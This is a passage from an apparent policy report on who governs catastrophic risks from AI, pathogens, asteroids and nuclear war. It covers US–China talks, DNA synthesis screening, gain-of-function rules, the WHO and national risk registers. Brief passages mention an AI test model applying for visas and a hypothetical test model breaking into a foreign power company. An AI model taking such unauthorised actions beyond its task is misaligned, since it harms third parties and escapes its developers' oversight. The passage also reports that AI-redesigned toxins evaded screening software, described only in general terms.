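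The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that neither government included this in a written statement after the talks. In November 2024, the White House did publish an agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. It is hard to verify that governments are keeping even a published commitment, and without a published text, nobody outside the talks can say exactly what the two sides promised.

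The incident channel may be more useful than the statements. If an American model under test broke into a Chinese electricity company, officials in Beijing might mistake it for an attack by the US military. A quick explanation could prevent retaliation, which was also the purpose of the hotline Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. But the US government can warn Beijing only if it knows about the break-in, and it learned only months later that an Anthropic test model had been applying for visas. The channel therefore depends on companies reporting incidents promptly.

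### How the arrangements compare

| | Lead agency | Is testing compulsory? | Can it stop a release? | Who hears of incidents? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | None; the Super Intelligence Force coordinates | No | No, though a court might order a halt | The task force, without a clear legal duty; California's emergency office, for some incidents |
| Britain | No regulator; the AI minister leads on policy | No | No | Regulators of essential services, for serious cyber incidents |
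| European Union | AI Office | Yes, by the developer; the Office can also test | No approval needed, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| China | Cyberspace Administration | Yes, for many public services | Yes, by refusing registration or suspending a service | Cyberspace Administration and other authorities, for serious cyber incidents |
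| South Korea | Ministry of Science and ICT | Yes, risk assessment by developers of the largest models | It can order a company to stop breaking the law | The ministry receives developers' safety results |
| Japan | AI strategy headquarters | No | No | No specific duty to report |
| UN panel and dialogue | None | No | No | Nobody |
| Network of institutes | Britain coordinates | No | No | Members may share findings |
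| US–China talks | None | No | No | The two governments, if they use the channel |

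## Who is responsible for biological risk

Governments have regulated dangerous pathogens for far longer than AI, so more laws and agencies cover biological risk. The work consists of overseeing dangerous research, controlling access to materials such as synthetic DNA, detecting outbreaks and responding to them. The United States, Britain, the European Union and China all divide these tasks among several bodies.

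| | United States | Britain | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Agencies that fund it, chiefly the National Institutes of Health (NIH) | Health and Safety Executive | National regulators, under EU directives | Science, health and agriculture authorities |
| Materials | Centers for Disease Control (CDC) and Agriculture Department for listed pathogens; a standards institute for DNA screening | Home Office and police for listed pathogens; voluntary guidance on DNA | National regulators | Health, agriculture and science authorities |
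| Detection | CDC, state health departments and Homeland Security | UK Health Security Agency | National agencies and the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control | National Disease Control and Prevention Administration |
| Response | Health department, its preparedness office and the states | Health department, Health Security Agency and Cabinet Office | National governments, with vaccines and drugs bought through HERA | State Council and local governments |

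### Risky research in the United States

Gain-of-function research gives a pathogen a new or stronger ability, such as spreading more easily between mammals. It can help scientists prepare for a pandemic, but it could also start one if the pathogen escaped. In May 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop funding dangerous research of this kind. He also gave the White House science office 120 days to write a lasting policy, but the office took more than 14 months.

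The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for work that could seriously harm society and that has, or has a substantial risk of having, any of these results:

- making a biological agent's effects more harmful;
- weakening immunity or vaccines against it;
- helping it resist treatment or escape detection;
- making it more stable or easier to spread;
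- changing which hosts or tissues it can infect;
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
- recreating an agent that has died out.

The first item includes mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image versions of life's normal molecules, which immune systems might fail to recognise.

If one of these results is only possible, a single independent review body must examine the project before an agency can fund it. But the scientist first decides whether the project needs review and confirms that decision in writing. The review body may randomly audit up to 25% of the statements that no review is needed. A false statement can cost a researcher or a whole institution federal life-sciences funding for up to five years. Wain-Hobson, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, supports putting responsibility on the scientists, who know their own experiments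 best but also have the most to gain from avoiding a review.

Other scientists think the definitions are too vague. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, told reporters that the policy could be too lax or too strict, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu. Forty projects that the government suspended in 2025 remain on hold, and about half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Experts quoted in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) fear that the restrictions will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. The suspended tuberculosis projects support that criticism, because the pause is meant to prevent pandemics and these projects are unlikely to cause one.

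Agencies had until 17 November 2026 to tell laboratories how to comply. In mid-November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes for its researchers, still showed NIH's guidance as pending. NIH is also rewriting the biosafety guidelines it first issued nearly 50 years ago. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes extending them from genetically engineered material to all biological hazards and reducing paperwork for low-risk research.

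The funding ban does not apply to laboratories that take no federal money. The policy only "strongly encourages" them to follow similar procedures, and according to its first footnote, stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research would require a new law. An older law, which also covers private laboratories, requires anyone who holds one of several dozen listed pathogens and toxins, such as anthrax or Ebola virus, to register with the CDC or the Agriculture Department, pass a security check and admit inspectors. A list works well for known threats, but a newly engineered virus may not be on it.

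### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Companies make DNA to order from sequences that customers send them, so a skilled person may be able to build a virus without obtaining a sample. Scientists demonstrated this in 2002 by synthesising poliovirus. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) recounts how some companies then began to screen orders voluntarily. They compare each order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If they find a match, they investigate the customer and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA.

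Screening DNA orders matters because, as Sandberg and Nelson found, the hardest step in an attack does most to limit who can carry one out. But screening costs money and delays orders, so a supplier that skips it can win business from competitors that screen. Gammack, who heads a DNA company, makes this complaint in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* and asks Congress to regulate his industry.

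In a hypothetical market of 20 DNA suppliers, 19 screen their orders and catch 95% of dangerous ones. An attacker who picks a supplier at random has roughly a 10% chance of getting dangerous DNA, and about half of that risk comes from the one supplier that doesn't screen. An attacker who knows which supplier that is will succeed every time. Improving screening at the other 19 would not stop this attacker, but if the twentieth screened as well as the others, the attacker's chance of success would fall to 5%.

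The May 2025 order also told the White House to replace the existing rules on DNA screening. It did so on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the deadline. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes how the new system will work:

1. Anyone who receives federal life-sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from a certified supplier.
2. The supplier must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code), verify the customer and keep records for at least eight years.
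3. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will write the standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences and try to get test orders past the screeners.
4. Screeners must report flagged orders to federal authorities such as the FBI.
5. Benchtop synthesisers, which print DNA inside a laboratory, must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

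NIH has given the researchers it funds until 13 July 2027 to start buying DNA from certified suppliers, and until 11 October 2027 to do the same for benchtop machines. Until then, they must follow the older requirements. NIST's duties under the policy depend on available funding, and a future president could change the policy.

Like the ban on dangerous research, the DNA rules depend on federal funding. A private company without federal funding can still order from a supplier that doesn't screen, and that supplier breaks no federal rule by filling the order. Senator Tom Cotton's bill, S. 3741, would have the Secretary of Commerce require all gene synthesis providers to screen orders and customers, according to The National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). A similar bill is in the House. Both will lapse in January unless Congress passes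 them, so NTI proposes combining them early in the next Congress.

The proposal has unusually wide support. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reports that the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in June calling for compulsory screening, as did leaders of companies that make synthetic DNA. Other firms would have to carry out the screening, so the rule would burden the AI companies much less than a limit on their own models would, though that does not make it a bad rule.

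### Who is left to detect and respond

The United States has bodies for every stage of an outbreak, but several have lost staff or lack permanent leaders.

| Body | Main job | Condition in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | Funds research on diseases, vaccines and treatments | About 20% fewer staff than in January 2025 |
| CDC | Tracks diseases and advises states | Has a director, but the head of its influenza division is missing |
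| Preparedness office | Manages the national stockpile and emergency medical support | Led by its principal deputy, Sean Kaufman |
| White House pandemic office | Coordinates the other agencies | One or two staff in July, compared with 15 in 2024 |

The names and vacancies come from *Key Global Health Positions and Officials in the U.S. Government*, a tracker by the health research organisation KFF. The health department, which Robert F. Kennedy Jr. leads, announced in March 2025 that it would cut about 2,400 jobs at the CDC and move the preparedness office into the CDC. KFF still lists the office and the CDC separately.

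The CDC has good laboratories, but state health departments collect most data on disease, and the CDC generally cannot order them to share it. The Department of Homeland Security runs BioWatch, a network of air samplers in more than 30 cities. Laboratories test the samples for a short list of agents that terrorists might release, and the results can take more than a day. BioWatch would probably miss a new virus that spread from person to person, because the tests detect only known agents.

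The health secretary can declare a public health emergency and release supplies, while the states hold most of the power to close schools or impose quarantines. The preparedness office also contains BARDA, which pays companies to develop vaccines and drugs that have no ordinary market. In August 2025 the health department cancelled 22 BARDA projects on mRNA vaccines, worth almost $500 million. These vaccines are among the quickest to redesign for a new virus, so the cancellations weakened the response to new viruses, which detection is least likely to catch early.

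NIH has lost staff and also changed its priorities. Van Beusekom (2026), in *NIAID Staffers Ordered to Remove Biodefense, Pandemic Preparedness Language on Website*, reports that NIH's infectious-disease institute told employees to delete the terms "biodefense" and "pandemic preparedness" from its website. About a third of the institute's $6.6 billion budget supports work on dangerous pathogens and other emerging threats. Its leaders say they want to focus on diseases that Americans face now. That is a defensible use of a research budget, but it leaves less money to prepare for a pandemic that may never come.

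Congress created the White House pandemic office by law after Covid-19 to coordinate all these bodies. A president cannot abolish it without Congress but can leave it empty, and Trump did so from the summer of 2025. Think Global Health's *White House Empties Office for U.S. Pandemic Policy* notes that, after staff departures, the White House had no senior official for pandemic preparedness, biosecurity or biodefence.

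In July 2026 Trump appointed Sara Brenner to run the White House's pandemic preparedness office. The New Republic's *Trump’s Pandemic Preparedness Team Is Just One Person* counts her as its only employee, while SEJ's *White House’s Pandemic Preparedness Office Has A Remarkably Tiny Team* (2026) counts two. The second may be Rachel Idowu, who handles biological threats at the National Security Council and works alongside Brenner. Two capable officials can brief the President, but they cannot also check whether half a dozen agencies have done their work. Brenner took over during an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo that was on course to be the worst on record. In September the Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* (2026) called on Trump to rebuild the White House's capacity and update the national strategies.

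### Britain, the European Union and China

Britain's 2023 Biological Security Strategy aims to make the country resilient to a wide range of biological threats by 2030, and the Cabinet Office coordinates the work. The strategy is not a law, so departments have no legal duty to follow it. The UK Health Security Agency, founded in 2021, detects and helps control outbreaks, mainly in England.

British oversight of laboratories depends much less on who pays for the research. A laboratory needs the consent of the Health and Safety Executive for the riskiest work with genetically modified organisms, whether its funding is public or private. Under a 2001 anti-terrorism law, laboratories must also tell the Home Office if they hold listed pathogens, and the police can require them to improve security.

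DNA orders are Britain's weak point because no law requires suppliers to screen them, though a supplier that finds a suspicious order can call the police. The UK government's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* still directs questions to the email address of the science department, which has been disbanded.

In the European Union, health policy belongs mainly to the member states. The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control gathers their data and assesses threats. The Health Emergency Preparedness and Response Authority (HERA), a department of the European Commission, handles medical supplies. It can buy vaccines jointly for many countries and pay manufacturers to keep production capacity ready, but it cannot close a border or order a quarantine. An EU citizen seeking to hold someone accountable for a slow response would therefore usually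 have to start with her own government. In December 2025, the Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would require suppliers throughout the EU to screen sales of risky synthetic DNA.

China brought most of these duties into one statute, the Biosecurity Law, which took effect in April 2021. It covers epidemics, laboratories, biotechnology, bioterrorism and biological weapons. The Communist Party's national security leadership sets policy, and a coordinating body brings together the ministries that carry it out. The law classifies biotechnology research by risk. Only organisations established in China may do medium- and high-risk research, and they must get official approval or register it. Buyers must register certain equipment and biological materials, and individuals may not own them.

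China's law applies to privately funded scientists in a way that the American funding rules do not. But the same political leadership decides both how to enforce the law and what to publish about failures. People outside the government have few ways to find out whether officials inspected a laboratory properly.

*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) argues that American rules could spread DNA screening without a treaty, because foreign suppliers would adopt them to keep selling to American customers. This is plausible for large exporters, and more so if Congress extends the rules to private buyers. The rules would have little effect on suppliers that sell only in their own country.

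### The World Health Organization

The International Health Regulations, last rewritten in 2005, are the main treaty on outbreaks and bind more than 190 countries. A country must assess a suspicious event within 48 hours and notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of finding that it might be an international emergency. WHO can also ask a government to confirm unofficial reports, but it cannot send investigators without the country's consent or fine a government that stays silent. The risk of travel bans also gives governments a reason to delay reporting.

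Countries amended the International Health Regulations in 2024. The changes, which took effect in September 2025, added a higher alert level called a "pandemic emergency" and required each country to name an authority to coordinate its compliance. The United States rejected the amendments. It then left WHO in January 2026, a year after Trump gave notice. WHO lost its largest government funder. American officials no longer have a vote on its rules, and they lost much of their routine contact with the people who hear about outbreaks first. They can still exchange information with other governments but must arrange it country by country.

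During Covid-19, poorer countries shared samples and genetic data, then waited for vaccines that richer countries had bought. The Pandemic Agreement, which WHO's members adopted in May 2025, is meant to fix this. Participating manufacturers would set aside for WHO 20% of the vaccines, tests and treatments they make during a pandemic, at least half of that as a donation. In return, they would get quick access to pathogens and their genetic sequences.

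The details belong in an annex that negotiators were supposed to finish by May 2026. They have not finished it, and countries cannot sign the agreement until they adopt the annex. Sixty countries must then ratify the agreement before it takes effect. Until then, no manufacturer owes WHO any vaccines under the agreement. Even afterwards, WHO cannot order lockdowns or vaccination, because the text expressly leaves those decisions to governments.

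### A weapons ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. Almost every country has joined, but the convention has no inspectors. It has about four permanent staff, while the organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons employs around 500 people and inspects factories. In *The Precipice*, Ord pointed out that the convention's budget was smaller than that of an average McDonald's restaurant.

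A country that suspects another of violating the Biological Weapons Convention can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block an investigation. The UN Secretary-General can investigate only after an alleged attack. The Soviet Union ran a vast secret weapons programme while it belonged to the convention.

Negotiators tried for years to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would expose commercial and defence secrets without catching cheats. The second objection has some force, because a vaccine factory may use much of the same equipment as a weapons factory, and a small laboratory is easier to hide than a missile silo. Unannounced visits would still increase the chance of catching cheats, especially in a large programme with hundreds of employees. In September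 2025, President Trump proposed using AI to verify compliance. An AI system could look for suspicious patterns in trade or scientific publications, but inspectors would still need permission to enter suspected sites.

### AI models that could help make a pathogen

AI could help an attacker in two ways. A chatbot could explain laboratory procedures to someone with little training, and a specialised biology model could design new proteins or genetic sequences. Companies that sell DNA worry particularly about the second, because a redesigned sequence may not resemble anything in their databases.

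A test published in *Science* in October 2025 demonstrated that weakness. Researchers at Microsoft and elsewhere used AI to write tens of thousands of altered versions of 72 toxins and other proteins of concern, then ran them through four companies' screening software, which missed many of them. After the companies updated their software, it caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. Nobody made the proteins, so some of those the software missed may be harmless. But the result supports NTI's view that NIST should test screeners against AI-designed sequences, and shows that cooperation can fix much of the problem once someone looks for it.

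No American body is in charge of AI models used in biology. The July 2026 policy exempts research done only on computers unless it involves a foreign country or organisation on the government's list of concern. Otherwise, the policy applies only when a scientist asks for federal money to make or alter a biological agent in a laboratory. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House science office will convene a group of agencies to monitor AI in biology. Senator Jon Ossoff (2026) wrote to the same office about the risks of AI and synthetic DNA, but it cannot regulate AI companies.

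The AI agencies do not fill the gap, because federal testing is voluntary and the June order on frontier models covers only hacking. California's SB 53 and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act both count expert-level help with a biological weapon as a catastrophic risk. But SB 53 and the AI Act identify dangerous models mainly by the amount of computing used to train them. The biology model ESM3 used about 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the European threshold and a hundredth of the Californian one. The European Commission can designate a smaller general-purpose model as a systemic risk, but a model that works only with proteins may not qualify. Britain's AI Security Institute studies biological misuse but cannot stop a release.

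A hypothetical American company illustrates how these rules fit together. It has only private investors and wants to alter an unlisted animal virus so that it spreads better between mammals. It designs the changes with a small biology model and orders the DNA from a supplier that has no federally funded customers.

| Stage | Who could intervene in the United States |
|---|---|
| Releasing the biology model | Nobody: it falls below California's threshold |
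| Designing the virus | Nobody, unless there is evidence of a planned attack |
| Ordering the DNA | The supplier, if it chooses to screen |
| Making the virus | No body has to approve it in advance, because the virus is not on the list |
| An outbreak | CDC, state health departments and the preparedness office |

If the company meant to build a biological weapon, the FBI could arrest its staff at any stage, because developing one is a federal crime. A company that was only careless probably wouldn't break any federal law on dangerous research until people fell ill. In Britain, the Health and Safety Executive would have to consider the laboratory work before it began.

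Biological risk is easier to regulate than AI risk in one way, because a designed virus is harmless until someone makes it, while a rogue AI agent can do damage from a computer. A law requiring every supplier of synthetic DNA to screen every order would guard against misuse of all biology models, including those that no government has tested. It would not stop an attacker who took a virus from an infected animal or used an old benchtop DNA synthesizer that accepts any sequence.

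## Whether anyone is responsible for catastrophic risk as a whole

Many agencies deal with AI or disease, but few governments have given anyone the job of comparing all catastrophic risks and finding the ones that nobody covers. The United States, Britain and Switzerland have each tried to form an overall view, but none has created an office that can make other agencies act on it.

### Why agencies for single hazards leave gaps

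A large asteroid impact, a supervolcanic eruption or a nuclear war could block sunlight and ruin harvests around the world. In the United States, NASA tracks asteroids, the Geological Survey monitors volcanoes and the Pentagon controls nuclear weapons, but none of them is responsible for feeding people through years of failed harvests. *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024) points out that the severe effects of these disasters would be very similar. One plan for feeding people could therefore cover all of them, but agencies that each handle one hazard have little reason to write it.

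Agencies also tend to neglect the worst cases in their own field. Suppose an agency deals with floods that kill 100 people every year and a rare hazard that has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of killing a billion. The rare hazard kills 10,000 people a year on average, a hundred times as many as the floods. But an official who works there for 30 years will be held accountable for floods throughout her career, and has a 99.97% chance of never seeing the rare hazard occur.

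CSER, a research centre on existential risk at Cambridge, adds that public administrations often lack technical expertise and imagination, and adapt slowly to new issues. Similarly, Rhodes and Kemp found that international climate policy focuses on average outcomes and has no mechanism for responding quickly if part of the climate system approaches a tipping point.

### What the US Congress ordered

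With the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, Congress tried to make the federal government consider these risks together. Under the U.S. Code, the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) must coordinate an assessment with officials from across the government, including NASA and the Treasury. Congress wanted expert estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years, separate estimates for the most worrying threats where feasible, and a forecast of whether the risk would rise or fall within ten years.

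The Act also requires a strategy for meeting people's basic needs after a catastrophe. The strategy must be designed for a situation in which power, water and communications have failed, state governments are largely out of action and the armed forces are too busy to help. FEMA must then test it in a national exercise.

The bill introduced in the U.S. Congress would have had a senior representative of the President co-chair a committee of agencies, and would have required the President to submit the assessment. According to *Senate Report 117-254*, the committee would also have judged whether the plans for keeping the government running were adequate for each risk. The final law gave the work to Homeland Security instead. Under the U.S. Code, the Secretary gains no new authority except to coordinate the assessments and reports, and so can ask the Pentagon for its view of nuclear risk but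 cannot tell it to change anything.

### RAND's assessment and what followed

Homeland Security commissioned the assessment from the research organisation RAND. It was due in December 2023 but appeared about ten months late. Pielke (2024) discussed it two weeks later in *Global Existential Risks*. The assessment, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), examined six hazards and concluded that the overall risk had been rising and would probably keep rising over the next decade.

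They could estimate the frequency of natural hazards from the geological record and astronomy. An asteroid about three kilometres wide, large enough to devastate the world, strikes roughly once every 10 million years, while a supereruption occurs about once every 15,000 years. They reported estimates of the probability of nuclear war this century that ranged from negligible to more than 80%. They called the likelihood of an AI catastrophe deeply uncertain and found little evidence with which to assess it.

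Willis and colleagues explain why they did not focus on probabilities, although Congress had asked for them. Their caution is understandable, but a treasury needs probabilities to do a cost-benefit analysis like Shulman and Thornley's. They also list ways to respond to and recover from the other five hazards but none for AI, because nobody knows what form an AI catastrophe would take. That is a weak reason to have no plan, since some consequences, such as a long power failure, are familiar from other disasters.

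The next assessment is not due until December 2033, when the AI chapter will be nine years old. The Act also sets no date for adding the strategy to federal emergency plans. The exercise is due within a year of that addition, and the final report to Congress within a year of the exercise, so a delay in adding the strategy pushes back both deadlines.

FEMA's future is uncertain. The Congressional Research Service (CRS), which advises Congress, describes staff shortages and competing plans to reform the agency, including recommendations that President Trump's review council issued in May 2026. A national exercise began in April, but the CRS found that the government has no formal system for tracking the lessons of such exercises, according to Legis1, a service that covers Congress. Several agencies also run national drills without coordinating them. In February, the Department of Homeland Security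 told the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that it had paused work on improving the security review it conducts every four years.

### Britain's risk register

Britain compares risks more often and more openly. The government publishes a National Risk Register based on a classified assessment. The January 2025 edition covers 89 risks. For each, officials describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario" and score its likelihood and impact. Each risk has a lead department that must prepare for it and manage the response, while the Cabinet Office coordinates.

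The method leaves out the most extreme disasters. A reasonable worst case excludes highly unlikely versions of an event. The top band for deaths starts at just over 1,000, so the register's pandemic scenario, with up to 840,000 deaths, gets the same score for deaths as an accident that kills 1,500. Human extinction would get that score too. This scoring may be adequate for decisions such as how many ambulances to buy, but it gives ministers no reason to treat extinction as a special case.

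Even the reasonable worst case can be far too mild. The 2017 register warned that a flu pandemic might kill hundreds of thousands of people, but estimated that a new infectious disease would kill up to 100. Covid-19 then killed more than 200,000 people in Britain. The public inquiry found in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. It also recommended abolishing the lead-department system for emergencies that affect the whole of government, because a health department cannot run schools, borders and the economy. The government kept lead departments but accepted a stronger role for the Cabinet Office in the largest emergencies.

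Officials treat AI as a "chronic" risk, meaning a long-term problem that gradually makes other dangers worse, and cover it in a separate analysis published in July 2025. That category suits disinformation or job losses better than a sudden failure. In Britain, the nine-day blackout in the invented case would resemble the register's scenario for a collapse of the electricity grid. The energy department would lead the response but has no control over the company whose AI system caused the blackout.

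### Switzerland's central office

Switzerland gives more of the work to one body, the Federal Office for Civil Protection. Its 2020 analysis compared 44 hazards by likelihood and damage, which the analysts converted into francs. A long winter electricity shortage ranked as the greatest risk, ahead of a flu pandemic. The office also runs the national emergency operations centre and a laboratory for nuclear, biological and chemical threats, so the people who rank the risks work alongside some of those who would respond to an emergency.

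Centralisation has not removed the bias against extreme cases. The Swiss analysts describe "considerable", "major" and "extreme" versions of each hazard, but compare hazards at the major level. The office also has limited authority, because the cantons, Switzerland's regional governments, handle most emergencies and other federal offices lead on their own subjects.

### What policymakers think of the system

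For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021) interviewed 16 people about why the system for managing catastrophic risk works so poorly. The interviewees worked on AI or biotechnology policy for the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations, the European Commission, companies or campaign groups. The interviews took place between late 2019 and 2020 and lasted 30 to 80 minutes each. Nathan and Hyams grouped the answers into four themes.

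One theme in the interviews was scepticism. Interviewees in quite different jobs thought current arrangements were inadequate and would improve only after a disaster. A UN official who worked on health security said in early 2020 that "if a crisis hits tomorrow, it's too late".

Under realism, the interviewees blamed competition between states and incentives to think short-term. A senior epidemiologist explained that public health agencies struggle to get steady funding for emergencies, which politicians regard as unpredictable. Another interviewee blamed lack of time more than bad motives, comparing legislators to single parents with three jobs. Several distrusted grand designs. The UN official predicted that turf battles would defeat any "lovely system" anyone drew up.

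The findings on influence were more hopeful. One interviewee had persuaded a senior congressional aide to change a few words in a directive, which secured a significant sum for research on the ethics of a catastrophic risk, even though the member of Congress did not really care about the subject. One interviewee thought that talk of global catastrophe scared senior leaders and that "tail end risk mitigation" would sound more familiar to them.

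Many of Nathan and Hyams's interviewees put more hope in scientists' codes of conduct, research funders, insurers and investors than in new state bodies. None of them proposed, unprompted, a commission for future generations or a similar institution, although academics often do.

The researchers found their sixteen participants through their own contacts, so the sample cannot represent policymakers in general, and not all of the participants worked on catastrophic risk. The participants' doubts about reform may also reflect reluctance to see their own institutions reorganised. Nathan and Hyams's most useful result is a distinction between two kinds of failure. Some risks get little attention because busy officials overlook them, and a new institution could correct that. Others persist because powerful states or companies benefit from the activity that creates them, and an advisory office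 will not change that.

### The treaties and bodies for each risk

Rhodes and Kemp looked for the international treaties and organisations that cover eight hazards. They counted a risk as globally catastrophic if it could plausibly kill at least 10% of humanity. They found no central body with the power to foresee such risks or coordinate the response to them.

International governance of catastrophic risks is very uneven. There are many treaties on nuclear weapons, climate change and disease, but most have weak enforcement. For supervolcanoes, there is almost nothing beyond networks of scientists, and no global organisation has a mandate to manage the danger, even though a supereruption is hundreds of times more likely than an impact by a three-kilometre asteroid, according to RAND's figures. No binding rules deal specifically with solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting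 sunlight. A 1976 treaty on environmental modification bans hostile uses but endorses peaceful ones.

The UN has an office for disaster risk reduction, but Rhodes and Kemp (2019) found that it concentrates on natural hazards below the catastrophic scale. When they wrote, AI had no direct international governance. European and Chinese laws on AI have since filled part of that gap, but there is still no central body for catastrophic risk. Sundaram and Mani (2025), in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, still think it almost impossible to say with certainty who would have to act in such a catastrophe.

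### Asteroids

Asteroid defence provides the clearest example of a specialised agency that works. NASA has had a Planetary Defense Coordination Office since 2016. Astronomers around the world send observations to a shared catalogue at the Minor Planet Center in Massachusetts, and they have found more than 95% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide. Congress also told NASA to find 90% of near-Earth asteroids wider than 140 metres by 2020. Outsiders can check progress against this target, which NASA missed by a long way.

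In September 2022, NASA deliberately crashed its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small moon of an asteroid, and shortened the moon's orbit by about half an hour. The target was harmless, but the test showed that an impact can change an asteroid's path. With enough warning, a small push can make an asteroid miss Earth, because the change in its position grows over the years.

Soon after astronomers discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4, its estimated chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 passed 1%, the level at which the International Asteroid Warning Network alerts governments. The estimate peaked at about 3%. Sundaram and Mani describe how the network shared information and organised more observations, which ruled out the danger to the Earth by April 2025.

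Asteroids are an unusually easy case because nobody creates them or profits from them, and their paths follow known physical laws. Politics could still complicate a deflection. Too weak a push might move the point of impact from one country to another, and the UN-backed group of space agencies that would plan a mission can only advise.

### Nuclear war

The chain of command for nuclear weapons is even clearer than the arrangements for asteroids. In the United States, only the President can order their use, and nobody else has to approve the decision. An aide carries a briefcase with the attack options, and the President proves his identity to military officers with a code from a card. The officers pass the order to the crews, who could launch land-based missiles within minutes. It takes more than one officer to fire a missile, and officers may refuse an illegal order, though they would have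 little time to decide whether it was illegal. Members of Congress have repeatedly tried and failed to require a declaration of war before a first strike.

This makes clear who would be responsible for an American launch, but not who is responsible for making nuclear war less likely. The Pentagon plans for war, the Energy Department maintains the warheads and the State Department negotiates treaties. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026, and no official was held responsible.

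International enforcement has a similar flaw. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the five states that had tested nuclear weapons by 1968 agreed to work towards disarmament. The same five states hold vetoes on the UN Security Council, which, Sundaram and Mani note, has never enforced that commitment.

### Responsibility by risk

The agencies and powers in this table are American.

| | Asteroid | Nuclear war | Pandemic | AI |
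|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who creates the risk | Nobody | Nine nuclear-armed states | Nature, laboratories and possibly attackers | Mainly AI companies |
| Lead agency | NASA's planetary defence office | None for reducing the risk; the President commands the weapons | Health department, with a small White House office to coordinate | None; a task force coordinates |
| Legal powers | NASA can search, warn and test, if Congress pays | The President can order a launch; the Senate must approve treaties | The health secretary can declare an emergency; states can impose quarantines | Agencies can test models if developers agree |
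| International body | Warning network and mission planning group | Security Council; an atomic energy agency inspects civil nuclear sites | World Health Organization | UN scientific panel, which only advises |
| What a private person can affect | Amateur astronomers can report sightings | Voters can press for arms control | Anyone can avoid infecting others | Voters can press for laws; AI company staff can report dangers |

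The arrangements are least satisfactory for the risks that people create. An office for nuclear or AI risk would have to restrain a president or some of the world's richest companies, while an asteroid office has no one to restrain.

### One central office or many specialised ones

A central office could take charge of dangers that fall between agencies, such as a global harvest failure. It could also compare risks on one scale, though this is difficult. Sundaram and Mani contrast Ord's estimate of a 1 in 10,000 chance of an existential catastrophe from a volcano this century with a 1 in 6 chance of a "civilization-threatening" eruption. These figures do not necessarily conflict, because an eruption could threaten civilisation without permanently ruining humanity's future. Someone has to decide which kind of disaster to count before the government can decide what to spend.

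The case for specialised agencies is that they have expertise and that reorganising them can do damage. An office of generalists could not track asteroids or test an AI model. In 2002 Congress merged 22 agencies, including FEMA, into the new Department of Homeland Security. Many critics blamed the merger and the department's focus on terrorism for FEMA's poor response to Hurricane Katrina in 2005, and Congress restored some of the agency's independence the next year. A central office is also easy to neglect. Trump, for example, left the White House pandemic office empty.

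It would probably be better to keep the specialists and add a small central office. The office should be able to name a lead agency for every catastrophic risk, demand a plan for the extreme case as well as the reasonable one, and tell the legislature when an agency fails to produce it. The 2022 Act gave Homeland Security none of these powers. Annual reports would also suit AI far better than the Act's ten-year cycle.

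Such an office would deal well with risks that officials overlook, like supervolcanoes, but it could not overrule a president on nuclear weapons. Without a new law, it also could not stop an AI company from releasing a dangerous model. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports that comprehensive federal measures on catastrophic AI risk seemed unlikely within five to ten years. The Democrats' victory in November may have made such measures more likely.

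## How far people trust governments with these risks

Most Americans want stricter rules for AI, and most doubt that their government can regulate it. These results come from different questions, which news reports often blur:

- Who should be responsible for the risk?
- Whom do people trust to deal with it?
- Does the government take the risk seriously?
- Do people want more regulation?

A voter may think the federal government is responsible for controlling AI, expect it to fail, and still want a new law. In this section, trust means a person's willingness to rely on an institution, as surveys measure it.

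### American opinion in 2026

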